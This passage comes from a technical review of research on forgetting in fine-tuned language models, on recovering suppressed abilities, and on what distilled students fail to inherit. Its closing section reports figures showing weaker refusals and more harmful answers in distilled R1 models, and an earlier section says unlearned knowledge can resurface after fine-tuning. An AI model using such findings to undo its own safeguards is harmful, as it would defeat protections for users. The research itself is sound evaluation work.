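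The reply is less effective against *RL's Razor*, which ran SFT at learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ with batch sizes from 16 to 128. It compared the best trade-offs it found between new-task performance and forgetting, so choosing runs by new-task score alone can't explain its result. *RL's Razor* also found that Qwen2.5 models at 3B, 7B and 14B reached high accuracy in chemistry under SFT only with substantial forgetting. Joshi and colleagues used the same chemistry benchmark, with settings inside those ranges, and gained 34.6 points at 7B with a loss of 1.4 points. They did not rerun the *RL's Razor* comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning, and the conflict is unresolved.

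### When a small learning rate teaches too little

The advice to lower the learning rate predates this dispute. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced losses in general capabilities while performance in the target domain stayed comparable. To balance the two better, they recommend TALR, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

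Both remedies have problems when the model has to learn the improbable tokens. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, trained models on facts about 200 invented authors, whose names and biographies no parent model could have already learned. The table gives accuracy on questions about these invented authors and the average change, in points, on four general tests.

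| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

FINCH is their own method, and it changes only the learning rate. Under assumptions that keep the network's weights and derivatives bounded, they prove that one update with learning rate η on a batch with loss L raises the loss on old tasks by at most

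C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The argument has two parts. A small step can change the probability of an old answer only in proportion to the size of the update, and the size of the update is at most a constant times η√L. High-loss batches, which are common early in training, can therefore do the most damage. FINCH sets η proportional to 1/√L, using a running average of the loss and a cap, so the first term stays roughly constant. Early steps are small and later ones larger, and every token still counts fully toward learning.

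The bound limits how much forgetting is possible, but Prashant and colleagues do not claim it is tight. It also applies to plain gradient descent, while the experiments used the AdamW optimiser. The experimental results support the schedule better than the proof does, but the comparison has the flaw that Joshi and colleagues identified. Prashant and colleagues chose each baseline's settings by its score on the new task, so the ordinary SFT row may show more forgetting than necessary. A fixed learning rate between those used in the two SFT rows might have come closer to FINCH's results.

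### LoRA

LoRA's low-rank correction limits the directions in which the model can change. The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, summarizes the usual finding. In the invented-author experiment, LoRA learned just over a point less than SFT and avoided 23% of SFT's loss of general capability in the Qwen model and 41% in the Llama model. Even with LoRA, the Llama model lost 15.7 points on IFEval.

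A low rank does not guarantee low forgetting, because it does not limit the size of the correction BA. A high learning rate can make BA large even if A and B are thin. A fair comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning would require tuning both for retention, and Joshi and colleagues list low-rank fine-tuning among the cases still to test.

### Replay of old data

Replay mixes material from earlier training into the new dataset, so updates that damage old abilities also raise the training loss. Prashant and colleagues point out that developers can seldom do this properly, because most companies do not release all their pretraining data. Mixed results from Thede and colleagues suggest that general-purpose data is an imperfect substitute.

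The parent model can replace the missing data. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested a method called re-invocation, in which the model answers general prompts after SFT and learns to match the parent's probabilities on those answers. For the chemistry model, this raised the general average from 53.4% to 60.2%, recovering a little over half of the loss from the parent's 65.5%, and lowered its chemistry score by only 0.2 points. The tool-use model recovered about four-fifths of its loss. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses on-policy signals, but supplies them through the training data without changing the training objective. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) by Marek, Cho and colleagues, which Joshi and colleagues cite for its work on learning rates, also covers self-generated replay.

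### Overtraining

How long the parent was pretrained can also matter. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where longer pretraining leaves a model worse after fine-tuning. In their example, a one-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower after instruction tuning than the version stopped at 2.3 trillion. They attributed this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. If they are right, a learning rate that is safe for one parent could damage another of the same size. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion examine the link between learning rates and overtraining in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), which Joshi and colleagues cite among the proposed explanations for why learning rates affect forgetting.

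### Causes and correlates

The best-established cause is the combination of learning rate and batch size. Joshi and colleagues reduced the capability loss from 33 points to zero by changing these settings while keeping the model, the data and the number of passes over the data fixed. They repeated each run with three random seeds. They changed both settings together in that comparison, but their wider sweep suggests that the learning rate is the main cause.

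Controlled comparisons also give some evidence that the source of the training answers affects forgetting. Chen and colleagues showed that fresh self-generated answers reduce forgetting, but at settings where SFT was doing unusually badly. The bar-exam result is better evidence, because both methods had their settings tuned for retention and SDFT still forgot less. But SDFT also has a teacher that supplies a full set of probabilities for each token, so the result does not isolate the effect of on-policy answers.

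Divergence from the parent has weaker support as a cause of forgetting in language models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal manipulated it directly only in the image classifier. In their language models, they found a correlation with forgetting (R² = 0.71). Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, and some of their runs diverged more but forgot less. Divergence could still explain why small steps and self-written answers both reduce forgetting, since each would tend to keep a model near its parent. Measuring the divergence of SFT models trained at low learning rates would test this explanation. If those models diverge a lot but forget little, the explanation is wrong.

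How far a model's weights move during fine-tuning probably doesn't decide how much it forgets. This distance predicted forgetting poorly in *RL's Razor*, and Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in it between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. The training loss on the new task did not signal forgetting either. For now, anyone fine-tuning a model has to test the old abilities directly. A few tests may be enough. Joshi and colleagues picked the same settings with three tests as with all nine on both of the new tasks where they compared the two.

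## Is a forgotten ability erased or only harder to reach?

When a fine-tuned model misses a question that the original model answered, the knowledge may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but unused. Researchers tell these cases apart by trying to bring the answer back without supplying it. Success shows that the knowledge survived, but failure is weaker evidence that it was erased, because a different method might have worked. In most of the experiments below, fine-tuning made abilities harder to reach well before it erased them, but erasure does happen.

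### Changing the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gave the best-known version of this idea in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). Prompts seldom state the kind of task explicitly, so the model has to infer it before it can apply the right ability. They argued that fine-tuning skews this inference toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data and leaves the abilities largely intact. If so, a prompt unlike the fine-tuning data should bring an old ability back. Since most fine-tuning data is in English, they translated prompts into other languages and recovered some abilities that instruction tuning and training on code had suppressed. If rewording a prompt restores an ability, that is strong evidence that the ability survived, provided that the new wording contains no part of the answer.

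Adding worked examples to the prompt is a less reliable test, because examples only help a model that can still learn from them. They helped the coding models that Harmon and colleagues studied, which tended to add unrequested code after an answer. But they made the loss look far worse than it was when Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained the 7B Llama 2 chat model on a series of classification tasks. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a scene continues, fell from 57.9% to 47.4% without examples and from 59.0% to 24.2% with five.

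### Asking for the same fact in two ways

A year earlier, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, had tested the same knowledge in two forms. The plain form checked whether the model gave "Tokyo" the highest probability as the continuation of "The capital city of Japan is". The instruction form listed four numbered cities and asked for a number. After they fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on six tasks in sequence, average accuracy on general tests fell by 10.2 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.9 in the plain form. The model still had the knowledge but had become worse at following the instruction. The study covered only one model, but the result fits Harmon and colleagues' later observation that models further pretrained on code or mathematics followed instructions and formats less closely.

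Similarly, a model that never produces the right answer when answering freely may still choose it over fixed alternatives. This shows that some knowledge remains, but it doesn't prove that full recall is possible, because recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than recalling it. A high probability for a true statement doesn't prove it either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) attributes the forgetting of newly taught facts to lost access, because the model still gave the true statements a high probability. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect, since it rests on one statement per fact and doesn't show that the forgotten facts can be recovered.

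### Retraining and relearning speed

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest retraining experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

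To test whether the facts were still in the model, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% when retraining started from a checkpoint in the first 150 steps, and to 96% when it started from the end of training. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, so they must have come from the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, a drop in performance caused by losing the link between a task and the knowledge it needs. Freezing the lowest layers while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the first group from 11% to 44%.

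If a model is retrained on the same items it is tested on, its final score can't show whether the ability survived, but its relearning speed may, when compared with that of a new model learning the same material. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using a small model trained on an invented grammar with four levels of rules, from pairs of tokens up to the whole sequence. They fine-tuned the model on text that used only half of the rules, and it soon stopped producing the others. When they retrained it on the full grammar at that point, it relearned rules at the three higher levels much faster than a new model learned them. After very long fine-tuning, it kept this advantage only at the top level.

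Slow relearning is harder to interpret than fast relearning. In a single run, relearning was already slowing down while the model's internal activations still seemed intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. In the same run, the lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

Relearning speed also gives little information about individual facts. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examines models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Fine-tuning restored knowledge in fewer steps when it had remained more accessible inside the model (a rank correlation of −0.70), but the accessibility measure did not show which facts would return.

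### Reading and changing the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a piece of information in a model's activations. Luo, Lee and colleagues trained probes on text that used the permitted rules and tested them on text that used the deleted ones. Accuracy stayed close to 100% long after the model had stopped producing the deleted rules. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. To test whether it could, they put deleted rules into the prompt and measured how well the model predicted what came next. Its predictions stayed close to the best possible score, so the model could still interpret rules that it no longer used in its own text.

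Researchers can also test this by changing a model's activations. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues used function vectors, which summarize a task by adding up the average outputs of the ten attention heads that matter most for it. Adding the parent's HellaSwag vector to a fine-tuned model's activations raised its HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average. A single vector can indicate which task to perform but can't hold the answers to a whole test, so much of the ability must have survived. Subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task adds nothing from the parent, yet it raised one model's score from 39.5% to 49.1%. The researchers reported the best result among five layers, which probably overstates the effect somewhat.

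Larger interventions recover more of a lost ability, but they are weaker evidence that the ability was still in the model. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network that corrects the final activations of a frozen fine-tuned model. In models fine-tuned on subjects that the method had not seen, it brought the average general score to 93.4% of the base model's. The method was trained on labelled examples of general tasks, so it may have added some of the ability it appeared to recover.

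### A collapse that reverses itself

Training sometimes suppresses a model's recall of old facts and later partly restores it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of invented people, drawing details such as home town and employer from a separate list for each group, with no entries in common. They then trained it on new people whose details came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined without recovering again.

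Palit and colleagues explain this with a simple memory in which each fact i has a key, the subject of the question:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ.

Here μ is a component common to all keys, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A layer of weights turns each key into a hidden state hᵢ. Early in fine-tuning, the hidden state of any old fact a changes at a rate of approximately

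dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together toward the new answers. The old answers lose out, but the differences between the old facts barely change. Even at the low point, most old facts in this simple model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers on their own list.

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that fixes the length of each hidden state. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part that identifies an individual fact. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, this also makes them harder to recall, and training reverses the shift.

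The same collapse appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with one billion parameters. The model recovered old facts when the new training data assigned random employers and cities to invented people, but not when the data covered real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift stays useful in the second case because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer. This explanation is tentative, since the two datasets differ in other ways. With both datasets, removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model also lost some of the new facts after the strongest direction was removed.

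### Solutions that come and go during training

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model misses questions it could solve only partway through training. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight versions of each model during training on mathematics problems and counted the questions that at least one saved version solved but the final version got wrong. They call this temporal forgetting, and it affected between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions, depending on the model and test. The abstract describes these figures as shares of the final version's errors, but the paper's definition and results treat them as shares of all the questions in the test.

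The largest gaps are poor evidence of forgotten reasoning because they come from GPQA-Diamond, where each question has only four options and guesses are often right. If eight versions of a model guessed independently, at least one would be right on 90% of the questions and the last would be right on 25%, a gap of 65 points. The model with the 56.1-point gap scored 25.3% at the end, which is about chance. On the two tests of open-ended mathematics, where lucky guesses are rarer, the gaps ranged from 6.4 to 29.8 points.

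Li and colleagues also drew 64 answers per problem from a mixture of all eight versions and compared them with 64 from the final version alone. The mixture solved 19, 13 and 4 percentage points more of the problems on three mathematics competitions. The extra solutions came from earlier versions, so they don't prove that the final model still had the ability to produce them. The success rate on individual problems rose and fell between versions, which looks more like shifting probabilities than permanent loss.

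### When knowledge is overwritten

Long training can turn suppression into erasure. In the grammar experiment, Luo, Lee and colleagues ran the fine-tuning for up to ten times as many steps as the pretraining. The probes eventually failed, and the model lost the ability to interpret the deleted rules in a prompt. They attribute the erasure to random noise in the updates. After t steps at learning rate η, updates in a consistent direction move the weights by about ηt, while random updates partly cancel out and move them by about η√t. The time to suppression should therefore scale as 1/η and the time to erasure as 1/η², and their measurements matched both.

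With ordinary language, the gap between an ability disappearing from a model's output and its internal representation deteriorating may be much smaller. A small model trained on English and French, and then on English alone, stopped producing French well before step 100, and its internal representation of French began to deteriorate soon after step 100. The model recovered French at once if French text returned to the training data before this deterioration began, but relearned it far more slowly if the text returned later.

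Palit and colleagues found that a high learning rate deepened the reversible collapse, so a high rate does not always mean more erasure. Joshi and colleagues avoided large losses by lowering the rate, and some of those losses may also have been recoverable.

Lack of space is another cause of overwriting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with six million parameters on English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish while penalizing changes in their predictions on text they had generated themselves. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve only by losing English. Under a strong penalty, models that were small or heavily pretrained failed to reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. Lost access can't easily explain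 this, because the penalty protected access to the old material. The penalty removed most of the forgetting in larger models, which had more room.

Learning many new facts does not necessarily exhaust that room. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. It stayed at about 96% when they trained only on known facts, so the new facts caused the loss. In another experiment, new facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused more forgetting as their number grew, while a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. Overlap with old names therefore mattered more than the amount of new material. This doesn't settle whether the lost facts were erased, since the model of Palit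 and colleagues also predicts a deeper temporary collapse when keys have more in common.

Models are much less likely to forget facts that stay in the training data. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) follows 43 biological terms whose identifiers a model already knew. The model's knowledge of these identifiers was 90% less likely to degrade for terms included in the fine-tuning data than for those left out.

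### What a later derivative can recover

A suppressed ability may return when someone fine-tunes the derivative model for another purpose, whereas an erased one can return only if someone supplies the data to teach it again. When Zheng and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 model on eight tasks in turn, accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and rebounded during training on a later one. When Jiang, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on one sequence of tasks, its object-counting score fell to 67% of its original value, then rose to 122% of that value two tasks later. A low score in one derivative model is therefore weak evidence that models made from it will lack the ability.

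Lost behaviour can also return, whether the developer wanted to keep it or remove it. Ten examples were enough to restore refusals in a model that had lost them, and unlearned knowledge can return without any relevant examples. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), networks trained on logical clauses recovered an "erased" clause after fine-tuning on unrelated ones. The fine-tuning moved the weights almost directly back along the path the erasure had taken. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the result shows that such a return is possible but not how often it happens.

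## What do distilled models fail to learn from their teachers?

A distilled student gets none of its teacher's weights, so it can learn only what shows up in the teacher's outputs on the training data. If it lacks one of the teacher's abilities, it may never have learned it, whereas a model that loses an ability during fine-tuning once had that ability in its own weights.

### How distillation works

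The simplest method, hard distillation, trains the student with SFT on the teacher's written answers, as DeepSeek did for its R1-Distill models. It needs only these answers, so it works even when the teacher is available only through a paid service.

Soft distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Both models process the same text, and at each position they assign a probability to every token in their vocabularies. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than one written answer because they also cover the alternatives. The developer needs access to those probabilities and, normally, a teacher and student with the same vocabulary.

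The usual measure of the gap is KL divergence, which depends on the direction of the comparison. If p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, then

forward KL = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

reverse KL = Σ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)].

Forward KL is large when the student gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, so it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL is large when the student gives probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. It lets the student concentrate on the teacher's top choices and drop the rest. Many developers also keep some ordinary training on the actual text:

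L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KL,

where L_CE is the ordinary next-token loss and α, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's share. On-policy distillation usually applies reverse KL to text that the student has written. The self-distillation methods that limit forgetting are a variant in which the model is its own teacher.

### Why rare facts suffer

Suppose the next token in a training text completes a rare fact, and the student gives that token a probability of 0.05. Ordinary training pushes up the token's logit, the raw score behind the probability, with a strength of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the teacher gives the token only 0.20, forward KL pushes the logit up with a strength of 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. (This leaves out the temperature scaling that many methods add.) Once the student's probability passes 0.20, the teacher's part of the loss pushes the logit back down. If the token is instead part of a calculation,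 the teacher might give it 0.98, which makes the push 0.93, almost as strong as in ordinary training.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found this imbalance in mid-training. This stage, between pretraining and instruction tuning, continues next-token training on a smaller, better-chosen collection of text. They trained a 1B OLMo 2 model, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on 60 billion more, with and without an instruction-tuned teacher. The table gives average scores in percent with the 7B teacher. Both KL rows use α = 0.5, and the last two columns show the same models after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

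| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning, final model | Factual recall, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.5 | 27.2 | – | – |
| Ordinary training | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

Distillation slowed the student's learning of new facts but did not make it forget on average, since factual recall rose under every method. Forward KL produced less than 60% of the recall gain from ordinary training. He et al. tried three teacher sizes, both KL directions and several values of α, and no setting beat ordinary training on recall. But when they trained a 1B model from random weights on the same mixture of text, a moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and recall.

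They explain the difference between the two stages by the teacher's entropy,

H = −Σ p_T(v) log p_T(v),

which is low when the teacher puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Entropy was lower on mathematics and instruction-following text than on general web text, and the teacher's top choice was more often right where entropy was low. He and colleagues then sorted factual questions into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the start of the answer. By the end of ordinary pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% of those in the highest. (They counted a fact as learned if the student's top choice was the first token of a correct answer.) The facts still to learn in mid-training were therefore mostly ones on which the teacher gave weak guidance. In the highest-entropy group, the mixed loss pushed the right token about half as hard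 as ordinary training. With α = 0.5, ordinary training alone supplies that half, so the teacher was adding almost nothing.

Distillation fell furthest behind ordinary training on high-entropy facts when He and colleagues compared the two methods within each group of facts. Because they compared within groups, the difficulty of learning rare facts under any method can't explain the whole result.

Their remedy, Switch Distillation, applies reverse KL to the 20% of tokens with the lowest teacher entropy and trains on the actual text for the rest. It averages the loss separately over the two sets, so the 20% count as much as the other 80%. Choosing the 20% at random lowered the reasoning score by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8, so selecting by entropy helps. He and colleagues report that the method preserves 96.7% of the recall achieved by ordinary training, but the model had most of that recall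 before mid-training began. Counting only the recall gained during mid-training, the figure is about 68%.

The gap in recall mostly closed in the final models, largely because the ordinarily trained model lost more facts in the later stages. Most of the evidence comes from 1B-parameter students, but a smaller SmolLM2 student showed the same pattern.

With Switch Distillation, the student scored 51.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, compared with 43.6% after ordinary training. But on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, it scored 1.8 points lower than after ordinary training, a loss that a multiple-choice test alone would not have shown. The starting model scored 26.9% on MMLU, barely above guessing, so some of the MMLU gain probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

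### A narrower range of text

Hard distillation can lose rare material more directly, because text the teacher seldom generates is also scarce in the student's training data. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, measured this with a chain of three SmolLM2 models. They treated the 1.7B model as the true source of language and trained a 360M teacher on 10 million texts it generated. They then trained a 135M student on texts generated by the teacher. They varied how selective the teacher was by changing its sampling temperature, since a lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely.

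Precision here is the average log-probability that the 1.7B model assigns to the student's text, and recall is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the 1.7B model's text. For both, values closer to zero are better.

| Training data for the 135M student | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
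| Teacher at temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Texts by the 1.7B model, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |

A more selective teacher made the student's text more typical of the 1.7B model, but the student covered less of that model's range. Cha and Cho consider this a good trade-off when quality matters more than variety, as in instruction tuning. Their measure of precision somewhat overstates the quality of the student's text, because bland or repetitive text also gets a high probability. The experiment covered only pretraining from scratch, so the size of the effect in instruction-tuned students is unknown.

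Shortcuts in computing the loss can do far more damage. On-policy distillation over a full vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so some developers compare only the teacher's k most likely tokens, after rescaling both models' probabilities on those tokens to add up to 1. The loss is then unaffected by how much probability the student puts on other tokens. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found that the student's probability outside the top 16 grew steadily during training. They distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, and the student ended up with 23.1% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25%. Adding one entry to the loss for the combined probability of all the other tokens raised the score to 76.3%. The problem appeared when teacher and student were far apart in ability and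 k was small.

### When less memorization is a benefit

Distilled students also reproduce less of their training text word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12B Pythia teacher on a million passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They trained one 1.4B model on the same passages in the ordinary way and another by soft distillation from the teacher. They counted a passage as memorized if a model given its first 50 tokens wrote the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the ordinarily trained model 0.17% and the distilled student 0.07%.

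Although the student memorized less, it predicted unseen text slightly better than the ordinarily trained model, with a loss of 2.85 compared with 2.87. The teacher's loss was 2.75. Distillation also reduced memorization in the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, where the students closed more than 80% of the gap in loss between ordinary training and the teacher.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the soft targets. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the actual next token toward 1 even where a small model has no good basis for predicting it, while a KL loss allows a flatter distribution. Soft targets can't be the whole explanation, because a hard-distilled student, trained with the ordinary loss on the teacher's text, also memorized 0.07%. That student memorized little because the teacher could reproduce the original continuation of only 0.33% of the passages, so the student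 rarely saw the wording used in the test.

Less memorization is a benefit when the training text contains personal data or passages the developer has no right to reproduce, but a drawback when a user needs exact wording, such as a quotation or a clause of a statute. The 50-token test doesn't measure whether the student also lost facts, since a model can state a fact correctly without being able to reproduce the passage it came from.

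The protection is also incomplete. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinarily trained model had not. The soft-distilled student memorized 18 of them and the hard-distilled student 50. Outsiders who can see only a model's answers can use only hard distillation, so the higher figure matters for teachers trained on private text. Most of what students memorized is easy to predict, because it was highly compressible text that the other two models had also memorized. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that the soft-distilled student had memorized and distilled again, the new student memorized only four.

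### Losses that the main score misses

A student that matches its teacher's accuracy can still differ from it in ways that matter to users. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, reviews evidence of losses in calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), declining to answer when information is missing, citing the right evidence, handling unusual inputs, and distinguishing requests to refuse from requests to answer. In one study of distilled code models that Wang cites, up to 62% of the behaviour tested differed from the teacher's in ways that accuracy did not reveal. Wang does not estimate how common such losses are, and the cited figures are mostly worst cases. Wang proposes that developers publish what a student lost and why the loss is acceptable for its intended use.

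*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much reasoning models wrote on each problem with how long people took to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 but averaged 0.34 for its distilled students. The students had learned to write long chains of reasoning, but they were worse than DeepSeek-R1 at matching the length of their reasoning to what a problem needed.

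### An ability that passes without matching data

Students can also learn things that their training text does not contain. Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, distilled Llama 4 Scout, which can process very long inputs, into a student with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained the student first on windows of 2,048 tokens and then on windows of 128,000. They filled the long windows with unrelated short documents, half of them under about 470 words, and blocked attention between documents, so the student never had to connect distant pieces of text. It was still better at finding information in long inputs than a model trained on the same data without a teacher.

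The explanation lies in how these models represent position. Rotary position embedding turns the i-th pair of numbers in an attention vector by an angle

m × b^(−2i/d),

where m is the token's position, d is the length of the vector and b is a constant. Huber and colleagues gave the teacher the same 2,048-token block 64 times in a row. Its ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same in every copy, but their probabilities and order shifted with position. In soft distillation the student has to match those shifts, so it gets a training signal about long-range position that the text itself lacks.

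The repeated-block test shows that the signal exists, but not that the student learned from it. The benefit also covers only retrieval and may not extend to reasoning over a long document. Still, the case shows that a student can acquire an ability if it leaves a trace in the teacher's probabilities. Students can pick up unwanted traits in a similar way. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on a 2025 finding that students can acquire a modified teacher's traits from training data unrelated to those traits.

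### Does safety pass to the student?

A distilled model's safety can come from its starting weights or from the teacher's answers, so a fair test compares it with both the starting model and the teacher. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, with a simple average added.

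| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (starting weights) | R1 (teacher) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 51.6 | 46.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 27.1 | 7.4 | 22.3 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 49.6 | 43.2 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 38.6 | 27.2 | 27.9 |

Zhou and colleagues stress that the student was less safe than Llama on all four tests, but on average it was about as unsafe as its teacher, R1. Its persuasive skill moved less towards R1's level than its safety did. On a five-point scale of persuasive ability in the phishing conversations, Llama scored 1.61, R1 2.89 and the student 1.96, so the student gained only about a quarter of R1's advantage. This is a single skill, graded by another language model, but the result goes against the idea that distillation passes on capability but not safety.

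Many other comparisons are against a model the student wasn't trained from. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports harmful answers in 30.5% of tests for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 14.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But DeepSeek built that student from a base model, which hadn't had the instruct model's safety training. The same is true of all the R1 students except the 70B one. The difference matters to someone choosing between the two models, but it doesn't measure what distillation removed.

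Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, also compared all six R1 students with instruction-tuned models. They describe an overall decline in safety, but their figures are more mixed. Four of the six students became worse at recognizing risky content in multiple-choice questions, by 3.5 to 9.8 points, and two improved. On risky open questions, the average refusal rate barely changed, from 60.7% to 59.4%, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The 70B student, the one with a valid starting point, refused slightly more often than Llama and gave half as many harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for the same pair with English tests.

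*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Instruction-tuned models scored 80% on safety and distilled models scored 20%, while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8% with reasoning training. The baselines here are also instruction-tuned counterparts, so the safety gap may partly reflect the same mismatch.

The causes of weak safety in R1's students are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues suspect that R1 itself had too little safety training and that training Llama on R1's answers weakened Llama's existing safeguards. Copying written reasoning may also produce fragile refusals. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1-Distill-Llama-8B's decision to refuse depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, while refusal developed more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper suggests that this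 may be because a student can learn to write reasoning that looks like its teacher's without that reasoning working as fully.

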